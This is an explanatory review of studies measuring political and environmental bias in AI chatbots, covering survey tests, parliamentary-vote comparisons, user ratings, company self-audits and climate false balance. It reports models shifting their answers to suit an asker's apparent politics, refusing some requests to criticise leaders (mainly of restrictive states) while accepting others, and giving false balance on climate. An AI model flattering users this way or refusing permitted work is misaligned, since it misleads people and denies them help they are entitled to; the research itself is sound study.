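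The running totals are 10%, 35% and 70% for the Republicans and 20%, 90% and 100% for the model. The differences add up to 0.10 + 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.95, and dividing by 3 gives about 0.32. The model is closer to the Democrats on this question.

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models and found that each was less like the American public in its opinions than any of 60 demographic groups were. Most were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models trained only on internet text were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate or conservative views. The OpenAI models further trained with human feedback were generally closer to liberal, educated and wealthier people.

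One of these models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Its answers almost always expressed approval of President Biden, whereas real Democrats were less uniform. A model can therefore give a group's most popular answer every time and still represent the group badly. The political lean of text-davinci-003 also varied by topic, and its answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives.

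Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) reports the researchers' warning that developers should not aim for models that match public opinion perfectly. The method works with any multiple-choice survey, and researchers have since given 31 models a German survey about the environment.

### Changing who asks

All these tests treat the answers as a property of the model. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether they also depend on who seems to be asking. They gave all 62 Political Compass statements, 25 Pew typology questions and more than 1,500 questions from the American Trends Panel to six models as they stood in April 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the API with no system prompt.

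When given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. The researchers scored the Political Compass statements from −2 to +2 with their own simpler formula, and the models' averages ran from −1.23 to −0.42. Agreeing with everything can't explain this, because agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 of the statements and the left-wing answer to 20. On the panel questions, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans 57–63% of the time. That rose to 75–82% on the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

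The researchers then added a sentence about the asker to the 500 most divisive panel questions and the two quizzes. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". In a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, they had each model state which answer the asker wanted to hear. The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses, excluding the follow-ups.

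| Asker | Panel questions on which models were closer to Democrats | How often models said the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative introduction reduced by 28 to 62 percentage points the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass, five of the six crossed to the right of centre. GPT-4o also moved right but remained left of centre, at −0.50.

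Many of the individual changes must have been small, even though the overall change looks like a complete conversion. On average, the answers moved away from Democrats' answers by about 0.15 in normalised Wasserstein distance, or just under half a step on a four-option question. One step is often enough to move an answer from the Democratic side to the Republican side.

The progressive introduction had much less effect. The rightward shift was about eight times as large as the leftward one, measured by how much closer the models came to the asker's party. Every model shifted further right than left, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

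The introductions might have worked as instructions to play a conservative or a progressive, since "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is slightly ambiguous. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the effect. But they found a weaker version of the same pattern when the asker claimed to be a researcher at a conservative or progressive think tank, which is harder to read as a request for role-play.

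### Sycophancy or a real lean

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the default lean is partly sycophancy. When they asked the models to describe the unnamed asker, 94% of the responses mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format. If the models associate such people with the left, they may already be tailoring their answers to a left-wing asker, so a progressive introduction would add little.

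A simpler explanation is that the models may lean left no matter who asks, and also adapt to users of either party. An answer that already resembles a Democrat's can't become much more Democratic, and this ceiling effect would make only the rightward shift look large.

The way the experiment measures closeness makes a ceiling likely. Each model gave one answer per question in the main test, while Democrats gave a range. In the invented example above, a model with only one answer would score as follows:

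| Model's answer | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| A fair amount | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Not much | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Suppose the model answers "a fair amount" by default. If it moves one step left for a progressive, it gets no closer to Democrats, because half of them chose "a great deal" and half chose something milder. If it moves one step right for a conservative, it gets closer to Republicans by 0.10. The model has adapted equally to both users, but the measure detects only the shift for the conservative.

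Similarly, in the real results, the progressive introduction raised the share of questions with answers closer to Democrats by 10 to 17 points but reduced the average distance from Democrats by only 0.010. Even that reduction disappeared when the researchers repeated the test and averaged four runs. The asymmetry remained, but the ratio is imprecise because its denominator is close to zero, so "eight times" is best read as "much larger".

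The main statistical argument for sycophancy is that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest right for a conservative user, with a correlation of 0.80. This counts against the idea that left-leaning models resist conservative users. But it is also consistent with a ceiling, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, because if all the models end up in roughly the same place, those that start further left have to move further. The correlation also rests on only six models, so the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.98.

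Models named the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants 75% of the time, which is more direct evidence. But a model may be naming the answer it would have given anyway. The models also rated the unnamed asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly at the midpoint of 4.

The best test of the two explanations is to replace the supposed researcher with someone else. Törnberg and Schimmel did this on the 30 most divisive questions, presenting the questioner as an "ordinary American", a student doing civics homework or a retiree filling in a postal survey. On average, the student made no real difference, and the other two moved the answers away from Democrats by about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the answers leaned left mainly because the models were adapting to an academic, the retiree should have changed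 them much more. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since the "ordinary American" moved its answers by 0.14, about a fifth of their shift for a conservative.

Models also move left readily when they have more room to do so. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write short comments on news events that contained evidence for both sides. They gave the models a profile of the user, based on one of the nine Pew groups, and had three AI judges rate each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The two most responsive models moved by as much as 9 points to the right for right-leaning users and 7 to the left for left-leaning ones, which is far from a ratio of eight to one. In a check of 100 comments, the AI judges' ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.63. Still, the result fits a ceiling on how far left models can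 move better than a general reluctance to move left.

The evidence therefore suggests that the models have a real default lean but also adapt their answers to askers on either side. Some of the lean may still be sycophancy, especially in GPT-5. Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that the lean would disappear with a perfectly neutral asker, and they doubt that such an asker exists. Their recommendation that tests vary the asker and report how much the answers change applies whether the lean is real or sycophantic.

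### Wording, language and answer format

Wording changes unrelated to the asker's politics can also change a model's score. Röttger and colleagues tried ten near-identical ways of asking for a view on each Political Compass statement. When they told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. The shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. On 23 of the 62 statements, the model agreed under one wording and disagreed under another, but its overall score stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings.

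Researchers can reduce the influence of any one prompt by varying many features of the test at once and averaging the results. In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues did this with eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, which anyone can download. For each model they drew 300 versions of the test, which varied in language (14 in all), introduction, instructions, answer labels and order of options. Reversing the order of the options cancels out any tendency to choose the first one. They ran the tests at three levels of numerical precision, because people often compress such models to run them on cheaper hardware. The larger models still leaned left and libertarian on average, so the lean is unlikely to come from one badly worded prompt.

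Changing the language of the test often moved a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale, while compression had little effect. Debevc's team found no simple divide between widely used and less widely used languages, as Slovenian and Persian could shift scores about as much as French or German. When the researchers told the models to adopt different political roles, the roles kept roughly the same positions relative to one another in every language. They conclude that the models' political outlook is much the same in each language, with some drift from translation.

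Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that language had a stronger influence in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*. They questioned nine models about 24 issues, many of them international disputes such as Kashmir and the Aegean islands. They asked each question directly, with opposing arguments, with both sides' arguments, in reversed form and in translation. Translation changed the most answers, and models tended to favour the country whose language the question was in. Of the 216 combinations of model and issue, 118 kept the same stance under every method.

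The two results are compatible. Political Compass statements are mostly general, so the Greek and Turkish versions should draw on similar ideas about topics such as taxes. Greek and Turkish writing about the Aegean islands is likely to differ much more, and a model that learned from both may reproduce the difference. A model's origin may matter too. DeepSeek, developed by a Chinese company, consistently supported the Chinese government's positions, while the other models mostly opposed them.

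### Votes in parliament

A few dozen badly chosen statements can also give a misleading picture. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) instead used 2,701 real motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the introductory arguments, told each model to vote for or against what remained, and compared its votes with the parties' votes. On the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain.

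In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. Models built specifically for Norwegian and Spanish showed the same pattern. Rewording the instruction changed some individual votes, especially in smaller models, but not the overall pattern. These results extend the evidence beyond American politics and beyond questions that quiz authors selected. However, the models were old or small, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini among the strongest.

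Agreement with a party is an imperfect measure of ideology. Governing parties often vote against opposition motions out of loyalty to their coalition, even when they sympathise with the content, and this loyalty does not affect a model's answers. A model that answers yes too readily will also agree most with the parties that support the most motions.

The researchers also estimated where the models would fall on the scales that political scientists use to place European parties. In the Netherlands, the models were near the centre on both economics and culture, and were much less culturally progressive than the left-wing parties they most often voted with. This may be because erratic voting pulls a model's estimated position towards the centre, much as random answers do on the Political Compass.

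A second experiment avoids most of these problems by comparing each model with itself. Chen and colleagues kept the text of a motion the same and changed only the party that had supposedly proposed it. Many models, including GPT-4o mini in all three countries, became less willing to support a motion when it was attributed to a right-wing party. Favouritism towards particular parties was weaker and followed no consistent ideological pattern. Since the motion hadn't changed, the drop in support is a clear departure from equal treatment, and a questionnaire without party names would miss it.

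### Test answers and ordinary conversations

These studies show that most of the models tested lean left by default under test conditions, but not how the models answer ordinary users, who rarely ask them to choose between four options. Someone who asks for help understanding a tax bill may get several paragraphs with arguments on both sides, and any bias may lie in what those paragraphs emphasise or leave out. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues left open whether the leans they had measured would appear in such answers.

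When Röttger and colleagues let models answer Political Compass statements in their own words, the positions changed again. But multiple choice doesn't necessarily exaggerate the lean. In an English-only test, Debevc and colleagues had models write a free answer first and then pick the option that matched it. These choices were somewhat further left and more libertarian than direct multiple-choice answers, although the difference was within the margin of error. The difference was larger, at 1.9 points economically and 1.5 socially, when Qwen models reasoned at length before answering. Only 12 versions of the test per model matched exactly across the two formats, so these figures are rough.

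Users also reveal their politics in ways that a one-line introduction can't imitate. Fu and colleagues found that the models most affected by a user's profile tended to be the least affected by an opinion the user stated. One of these models, Kimi K2.5, followed the profile strongly but moved away from stated opinions. A model could therefore appear steady in a test that uses only one kind of cue when it isn't. In real accounts, personalisation can give the chatbot further cues.

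## Studies of what models write about politics

To find out whether a model leans when it explains a policy, makes a case or drafts a post, researchers have to turn its text into a score. They do this in five steps:

1. Collect prompts on a range of political topics, ideally ones that resemble real requests.
2. Have each model answer all of them.
3. Have raters score every answer by the same rule, such as whether it presents one side or both.
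4. Have other raters score some of the same answers, and check how often they agree.
5. Average the scores by model, topic or task.

The raters can be ordinary users, trained coders or AI models used as judges. Users know best how an answer comes across to them, but they may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant, and they can easily miss arguments the answer left out. Trained coders can learn to look for omissions, but they are slow, so most studies can hire only a few, and their coding rules depend on someone's judgment of what is neutral. AI judges can rate 100,000 texts, but they may share the political lean of the models they rate, favour answers from their own model family, or change their scores when the researcher swaps the order of two answers. High agreement among raters doesn't rule out these errors, because the raters may share the same blind spot.

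Political bias can be measured without raters. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) had GPT-4 write about themes such as government size from the perspective of an average, a left-wing and a right-wing American. They then used a language model to calculate which of the two partisan texts the "average" text resembled more. It was closer to the left-wing text on most themes, but closer to the right-wing text on US military supremacy. The method's weakness is that GPT-4 wrote all three texts, so if its right-wing American is a caricature, the average American will look left-wing by comparison.

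### What readers perceive

Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. Participants saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names, and made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

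On 18 of the 30 questions, participants perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, followed by those of Elon Musk's company xAI. The average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in those of seven. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a slant, because the Republicans' ratings might reflect their own distance from the middle, while Democrats had no such reason to find the answers too left-wing.

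One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder, and participants rated it as left-leaning.

The researchers also tested a short instruction telling the model to take a neutral stance. A Google model given this instruction presented strong arguments from both sides of the death penalty debate and acknowledged uncertainty. Participants saw less slant in the neutral answers, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model that wrote them. The Polarization Research Lab found that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. But the neutral answers also contained more words such as "complex" and "balance". A model could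 add such words without adding the missing arguments, so user ratings alone can't establish how much of the improvement was in tone.

Hall accepts that an answer can be correct and still seem slanted. The study mostly avoids this problem because its questions are about values, but for the same reason its results don't apply to factual questions. The results also go out of date. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports a newer round of ratings, from late summer 2025, in which Grok was rated the furthest left of the major models. Companies can't easily repeat a survey of 10,000 people for every new version of a model, which is one reason they use AI judges.

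### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests

OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, with slants ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the angriest conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 then graded each answer from 0 to 1 on OpenAI's five types of political bias.

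OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models score about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, and angry ones produced a moderate amount. Angry liberal questions had a stronger effect than angry conservative ones. Because the score measures the size of a slant but not its direction, it can't place a model on the left or the right, but it also keeps opposite slants from canceling out.

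OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because the total includes responses on unrelated subjects, such as recipes and code. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, up to a tenth of the political responses could be biased without the overall rate going above 0.01%. OpenAI's researchers expect the public to perceive more bias than they measured, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

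Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also recorded refusals and whether the responses acknowledged opposing views.

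| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran without theirs, so the conditions were not quite equal. The test also covers only part of what people mean by bias. A model that writes equally good essays for both parties on request gets a perfect score, even if it takes the Democrats' side whenever a user asks an open question.

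Hall objects to companies grading themselves for three reasons: a model with a political bias may be unable to detect it, the public has little reason to trust the result, and in the Stanford and Dartmouth data, models and Americans often rated slant differently. The last reason is the most serious, although the disagreement doesn't prove that the models were wrong, since users make mistakes too.

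Anthropic addressed part of this objection by having other models grade a sample of the pairs. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of them and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people. But raw agreement is easy to achieve when nearly every pair passes. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

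$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The scores in the table average about 90%. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is about 0.56 for the AI graders' 92% agreement and 0.17 for the human graders' 85%. These figures are rough because the sample and the human test may have had different pass rates. They suggest that the AI graders agree moderately well, and that even people find it hard to agree on which individual pairs are even-handed.

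The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only said the issue was complex, without doing what the user had asked. Claude failed such pairs. Llama's low score depends partly on how strictly the grader interprets the rule, and Claude's interpretation seems closer to what a user would want.

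### American questions and Swedish writing tasks

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested six models on American political controversies. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. Its answers supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system, and only one was exclusively right-leaning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. It was also the only model to offer an argument in favour of the United States conquering new territory by force.

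Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were exclusively left-leaning. On trans rights it took only the right-wing position, which matches Musk's own. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at xAI adjusted the model on particular topics. That is plausible, but the answers alone can't confirm it.

The other test, reported in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), came from a team led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, the team took 97 policy proposals from popular online voting guides, added ten of its own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief, a speech or a tweet. Each combination had a neutral version, a version calling the proposal a good idea and a version calling it a bad idea. Six models produced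 148,302 texts in Swedish, nearly all of them usable.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each text was only for the proposal, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against it or only against it, or whether the model had refused. The researchers converted the first five labels into scores from +2 to −2 and averaged them. For example, Grok wrote 77 texts in response to the neutral prompts about introducing a third legal gender. There were 11 only for, 1 mostly for, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against, 20 only against and 3 refusals. Leaving out the refusals, its position was

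$$\frac{2(11) + 1 - 17 - 2(20)}{74} \approx -0.46.$$

The other five models averaged +0.83. The voting guides also listed each party's position, from −2 to +2, so the researchers could calculate each model's distance from each party across the 97 proposals.

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the large centre-left party, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52. But the other parties weren't much further away, and none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as the main result. Unlike the other five, Grok was about as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, as to the Social Democrats, and it took more conservative positions on migration, crime and gender. On whether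 health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03.

The models' place in the middle may partly result from the wording of the prompts. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites arguments in favour. No model argued against any of the 107 proposals in most of its neutral-prompt texts, even though the list includes leaving the EU and leaving NATO. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79 for the repeal), which are proposals from opposite ends of Swedish politics. A model that supports every proposal it is given will end up near the middle if the list contains enough proposals from each side.

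The distance measure has a similar problem. If a model scores a neutral 0 on every issue, its distance from a party is the average strength of that party's own positions. That average is 1 if the party always "agrees" or "disagrees", and 2 if it always does so "completely". The closest party would be the one with the mildest positions, even though the model's texts agreed with no party. This matters most for OpenAI's model, whose texts were mainly neutral on 77 of the 107 issues.

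Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all six received the same prompts. Grok wrote one-sided texts in favour of a proposal more often than most, which may explain some of its support for tougher sentences and deportations. This can't explain its opposition to a third legal gender, which the other models supported. The exact scores could still change, because the researchers had not finished checking the AI judge against two human coders, who were due to label 540 of the texts.

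The two tests differ most on OpenAI's models:

| Company | The Post: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Chalmers: issues on which most texts were neutral |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 77 of 107 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 of 107 |
| Gab | 50% | Not tested |
| Anthropic | 43% | 31 of 107 |
| xAI | 40% | 9 of 107 |
| Google | 7% | 43 of 107 |
| Mistral | Not tested | 22 of 107 |

Different model versions may explain some of this contrast, since the Post tested GPT-5.5 and the Chalmers team tested the version OpenAI labels "GPT Chat Latest". But both tested Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the contrast must also come from differences between the tests.

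The task is one likely reason. Asking whether to abolish the death penalty invites a verdict, while policy briefs and news articles by convention present several viewpoints. The scoring rules also differ. The Post classifies answers by whether their arguments are left-wing, right-wing or both. The Chalmers labels record only whether a text supports the proposal, and an explanation with no arguments counts as neutral. A model that wrote one-sidedly in favor of every proposal, left-wing or right-wing, would look extreme in the first column but moderate in its distance from the parties.

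The political centre differs between countries. Sweden has higher taxes and a larger welfare state than the United States, so a position on the American left can be close to the Swedish middle. Bruinsma and colleagues cite an American study with a similar design, in which all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Because the designs were similar, the contrast with their own result suggests that the political setting explains part of the difference between their result and the Post's. An experiment that gave the same models both sets of prompts and scored the answers by both rules could separate the causes.

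Neither result describes what a regular user sees. Models adapt to what they know of a user's politics, and Bruinsma stresses that the Chalmers prompts had no earlier conversation behind them. The models also followed instructions readily. When the prompt called a proposal a bad idea, at least 97% of each model's texts argued against it, and when it called the proposal a good idea, 83–93% argued for it.

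### Criticism of leaders and judgements about wars

A refusal can also favour one side. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write protest flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. The first group is roughly Western democracies and the second authoritarian states, though the second also includes Thailand, where a strict law forbids insulting the monarchy.

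AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law when it refused, even though the requests came from Australia and the models ran mainly on computers in the United States. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the pamphlet about Trump without mentioning the policy. These explanations are poor evidence of the real cause because a model can't reliably report why it produced an answer.

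One defence of the models for treating these cases differently is that a protest flyer can put someone in prison in one country and not in another. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited the danger to the user. That danger might justify a warning, but it is a weak reason to refuse to write a poem for someone in Australia. The Oversight Board used few prompts and doesn't claim to know the cause of the differences, which could be the training text, safety training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture.

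In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft policy about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls that premise speculative and argues that the Oversight Board has documented a different, real problem. The Board's finding doesn't fit easily on a left–right scale, and most tests of political bias would miss it.

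*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat both sides of a war equally. It used 61 hypothetical scenarios of aggression, war crimes and other violations of international law. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that the attacker and the victim were swapped. Seven models classified the crime, rated its severity and argued for each side. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared 5,600 pairs of responses, scoring each pair's inconsistency from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria, including loaded language, legal standards and the assignment of blame.

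Two long answers will always differ somewhat, so the researchers used invented countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and real pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, as a baseline. All seven models were less consistent when the countries were in conflict or tension, as with Russia and Ukraine or China and the United States. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, on a scale of 0 to 15.

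For some models, much of the gap arose because they refused the task, or called the scenario false, for only one of the two countries. This isn't always favouritism, since a model trained on text about the war in Ukraine may treat one version of an invasion as more plausible than the other. All the scenarios were set in the future to reduce this problem.

The researchers checked their AI judge more thoroughly than most. They had it score each pair in both orders, added a second judge from another company, hid the country names from both judges on a subset, and had two people rate 50 pairs. The models' ranking and the main conclusions held up. The study therefore gives good evidence of unequal treatment in these seven publicly downloadable models, but the researchers did not test the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

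### The dispute over neutrality

Most of these tests assume that a model should be neutral on political questions, a standard that US federal purchasing rules now include. Researchers disagree about whether a left-wing lean is always a fault and whether neutrality is possible.

Some people treat a lean on contested values as bias whatever its cause. Two people can agree on every fact about the death penalty and still disagree about it, because one gives more weight to retribution and the other to the risk of executing an innocent person. No evidence can show that either has the wrong priorities, so on this view a model that regularly favours one of them is biased. It makes no difference to the user whether the lean came from internet text, human raters or a company's instructions. Motoki and colleagues go further and treat the distance between ChatGPT's values and those of the average American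 as a misalignment that could distort public debate.

Others reply that some of the apparent lean reflects evidence. The Decoder criticises the Post's categories, arguing that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. A model that gave them equal space would be less accurate. This argument is stronger for science than for rights. Researchers can check a claim about the climate against measurements, but people who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about what human rights require, so the question remains political.

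The evidence argument also can't explain the whole pattern. Hall and colleagues chose questions without a factual answer, and participants from both parties still saw a lean to the left. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), who examined the politics of seven models, describe the causes of this lean as unclear.

A more basic objection is that no answer is neutral to everyone. Someone has to decide which views deserve space, and a model that gives equal weight to two views leaves out a third. Bruinsma and colleagues accept that complete neutrality is not feasible and not necessarily desirable. Hall adds that a cautious middle position can favour the status quo, which is itself a political outcome, and that companies will have to decide which values they won't compromise on. In early 2024, Gemini gave no definite answer when asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society,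 and hardly anyone would call that response unbiased in a useful sense.

No answer is perfectly neutral, but some come closer than others, even in the eyes of people who disagree about politics. In Hall's data, Democrats, Republicans and independents disagreed about how far the models leaned, but all three groups gave their highest quality ratings to the answers that participants scored as unslanted. On the death penalty, the Google model's answer did better than Alibaba's because it included arguments that Alibaba's left out, and a supporter of abolition could recognise that without changing their mind.

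Many political questions mix facts and values, and these are the hardest to judge. The death penalty debate, for example, includes both the empirical question of whether executions deter murder and the moral question of whether deterrence would justify them. Hall proposes that models state conclusions where the evidence is overwhelming and present the competing views where the answer depends on values, and that companies publish how they decide which is which. This is a sensible standard for clear cases, but it moves the dispute to borderline ones, where people who disagree about an issue often also disagree about how much of it the evidence has settled.

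## Studies of what models say about the environment

Like many political questions, environmental ones often mix facts and values. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to give up flying needs to know how much carbon dioxide a flight emits, which researchers can measure, and how much a holiday is worth to them, which researchers can't. Critics make three claims about chatbots in this field, and often run them together:

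- models misstate environmental facts
- models favour certain solutions to environmental problems
- models express greener attitudes than the public

Each claim needs its own reference point. Researchers can check facts against the scientific record and attitudes against a survey, but to judge solutions they need a view of which policies a model should discuss. One claim could be true of a model even if the others are false. For example, a model could get every measurement right and still recommend only solutions that are no more ambitious than recycling.

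### Errors of fact

In *Can Large Language Models Bridge the Gap in Environmental Knowledge?*, Smail, Santandreu Calonge and colleagues (2025) gave six models a standard 30-question test on subjects from ecology to pollution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every question correctly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 each scored 28, GPT-3.5 scored 24 and Llama 2 scored 22. Only Llama 2 missed any of the climate questions. The two weakest models were also among the oldest, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main problem with current models.

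A test like this counts errors but ignores their direction, so it can't show whether models lean one way. *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (Tamang, 2025) did test for direction, using statements about climate impacts from the 2023 Synthesis Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The models frequently overestimated the impacts compared with the expert consensus.

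Telling a model to respond as a climate scientist made it exaggerate more, rather than bringing it closer to the experts. One possible reason is that models learn how scientists sound partly from news stories and campaigns, which tend to quote scientists' starkest warnings.

### False balance on climate

False balance, the equal treatment of a strong case and a weak one, can occur without any false statement. An answer could correctly report that nearly all climate scientists attribute recent warming to humans and that some people disagree, but give both views equal space. Fact-checking would not detect this, so researchers have to measure emphasis instead.

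*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether models resort to false balance when a user doubts climate science. It used three small models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each climate question came in four versions, in which the user was neutral, worried, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Some questions were about established facts, such as the human role in warming since 1950. In others, the user stated a common myth for the model to correct.

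An AI judge scored false balance from 0 to 3, and the scores stayed near zero for every kind of user. Such a coarse scale could miss small changes, so Cheon also counted phrases and combined the counts into an index,

$$F = h + b - a,$$

where $h$ is the rate of hedging phrases, $b$ the rate of phrases that present the matter as two-sided, and $a$ the rate of phrases that assert the consensus. A higher $F$ is supposed to mean more false balance.

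The index can mislead, because a rise in $a$ lowers it even if the amount of false balance stays the same. This happened with Llama when the user was strongly sceptical, as $a$ rose from 0.066 to 0.185 while $h$ and $b$ hardly changed. Llama's answers therefore stated the consensus more firmly rather than retreating from it. Qwen's answers changed in the same direction by about half as much, and Mistral's hardly changed. To check that Llama's change was more than a matter of vocabulary, Cheon had a judge compare pairs of answers to the same question. The judge rated the answer to the sceptic as firmer in 63.6% of pairs, against the 50% expected by chance.

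Mistral may have kept to the consensus because the user's doubt barely affected its processing, so a longer or blunter challenge could still sway it. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral.

Longer conversations produced different results. Over five turns of growing pressure, Llama's average firmness hardly changed, but its corrections of myths became firmer by 0.50 points and its statements of established facts became weaker by 0.38. Testing one question at a time would not reveal this. Cheon's results are reassuring about single climate questions, but they come from models much smaller than those behind the main chatbots.

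### Grok's climate answers

Scientific American's 2025 news report *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* gives an example of false balance. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked Grok 3 whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. Grok cited American government scientists on the risks, then set their findings against the claims of people who play the risks down. A reporter who asked the same question got a similar answer, and on a second try Grok's answer included the line "extreme rhetoric on both sides muddies the water". ChatGPT and Gemini both answered yes.

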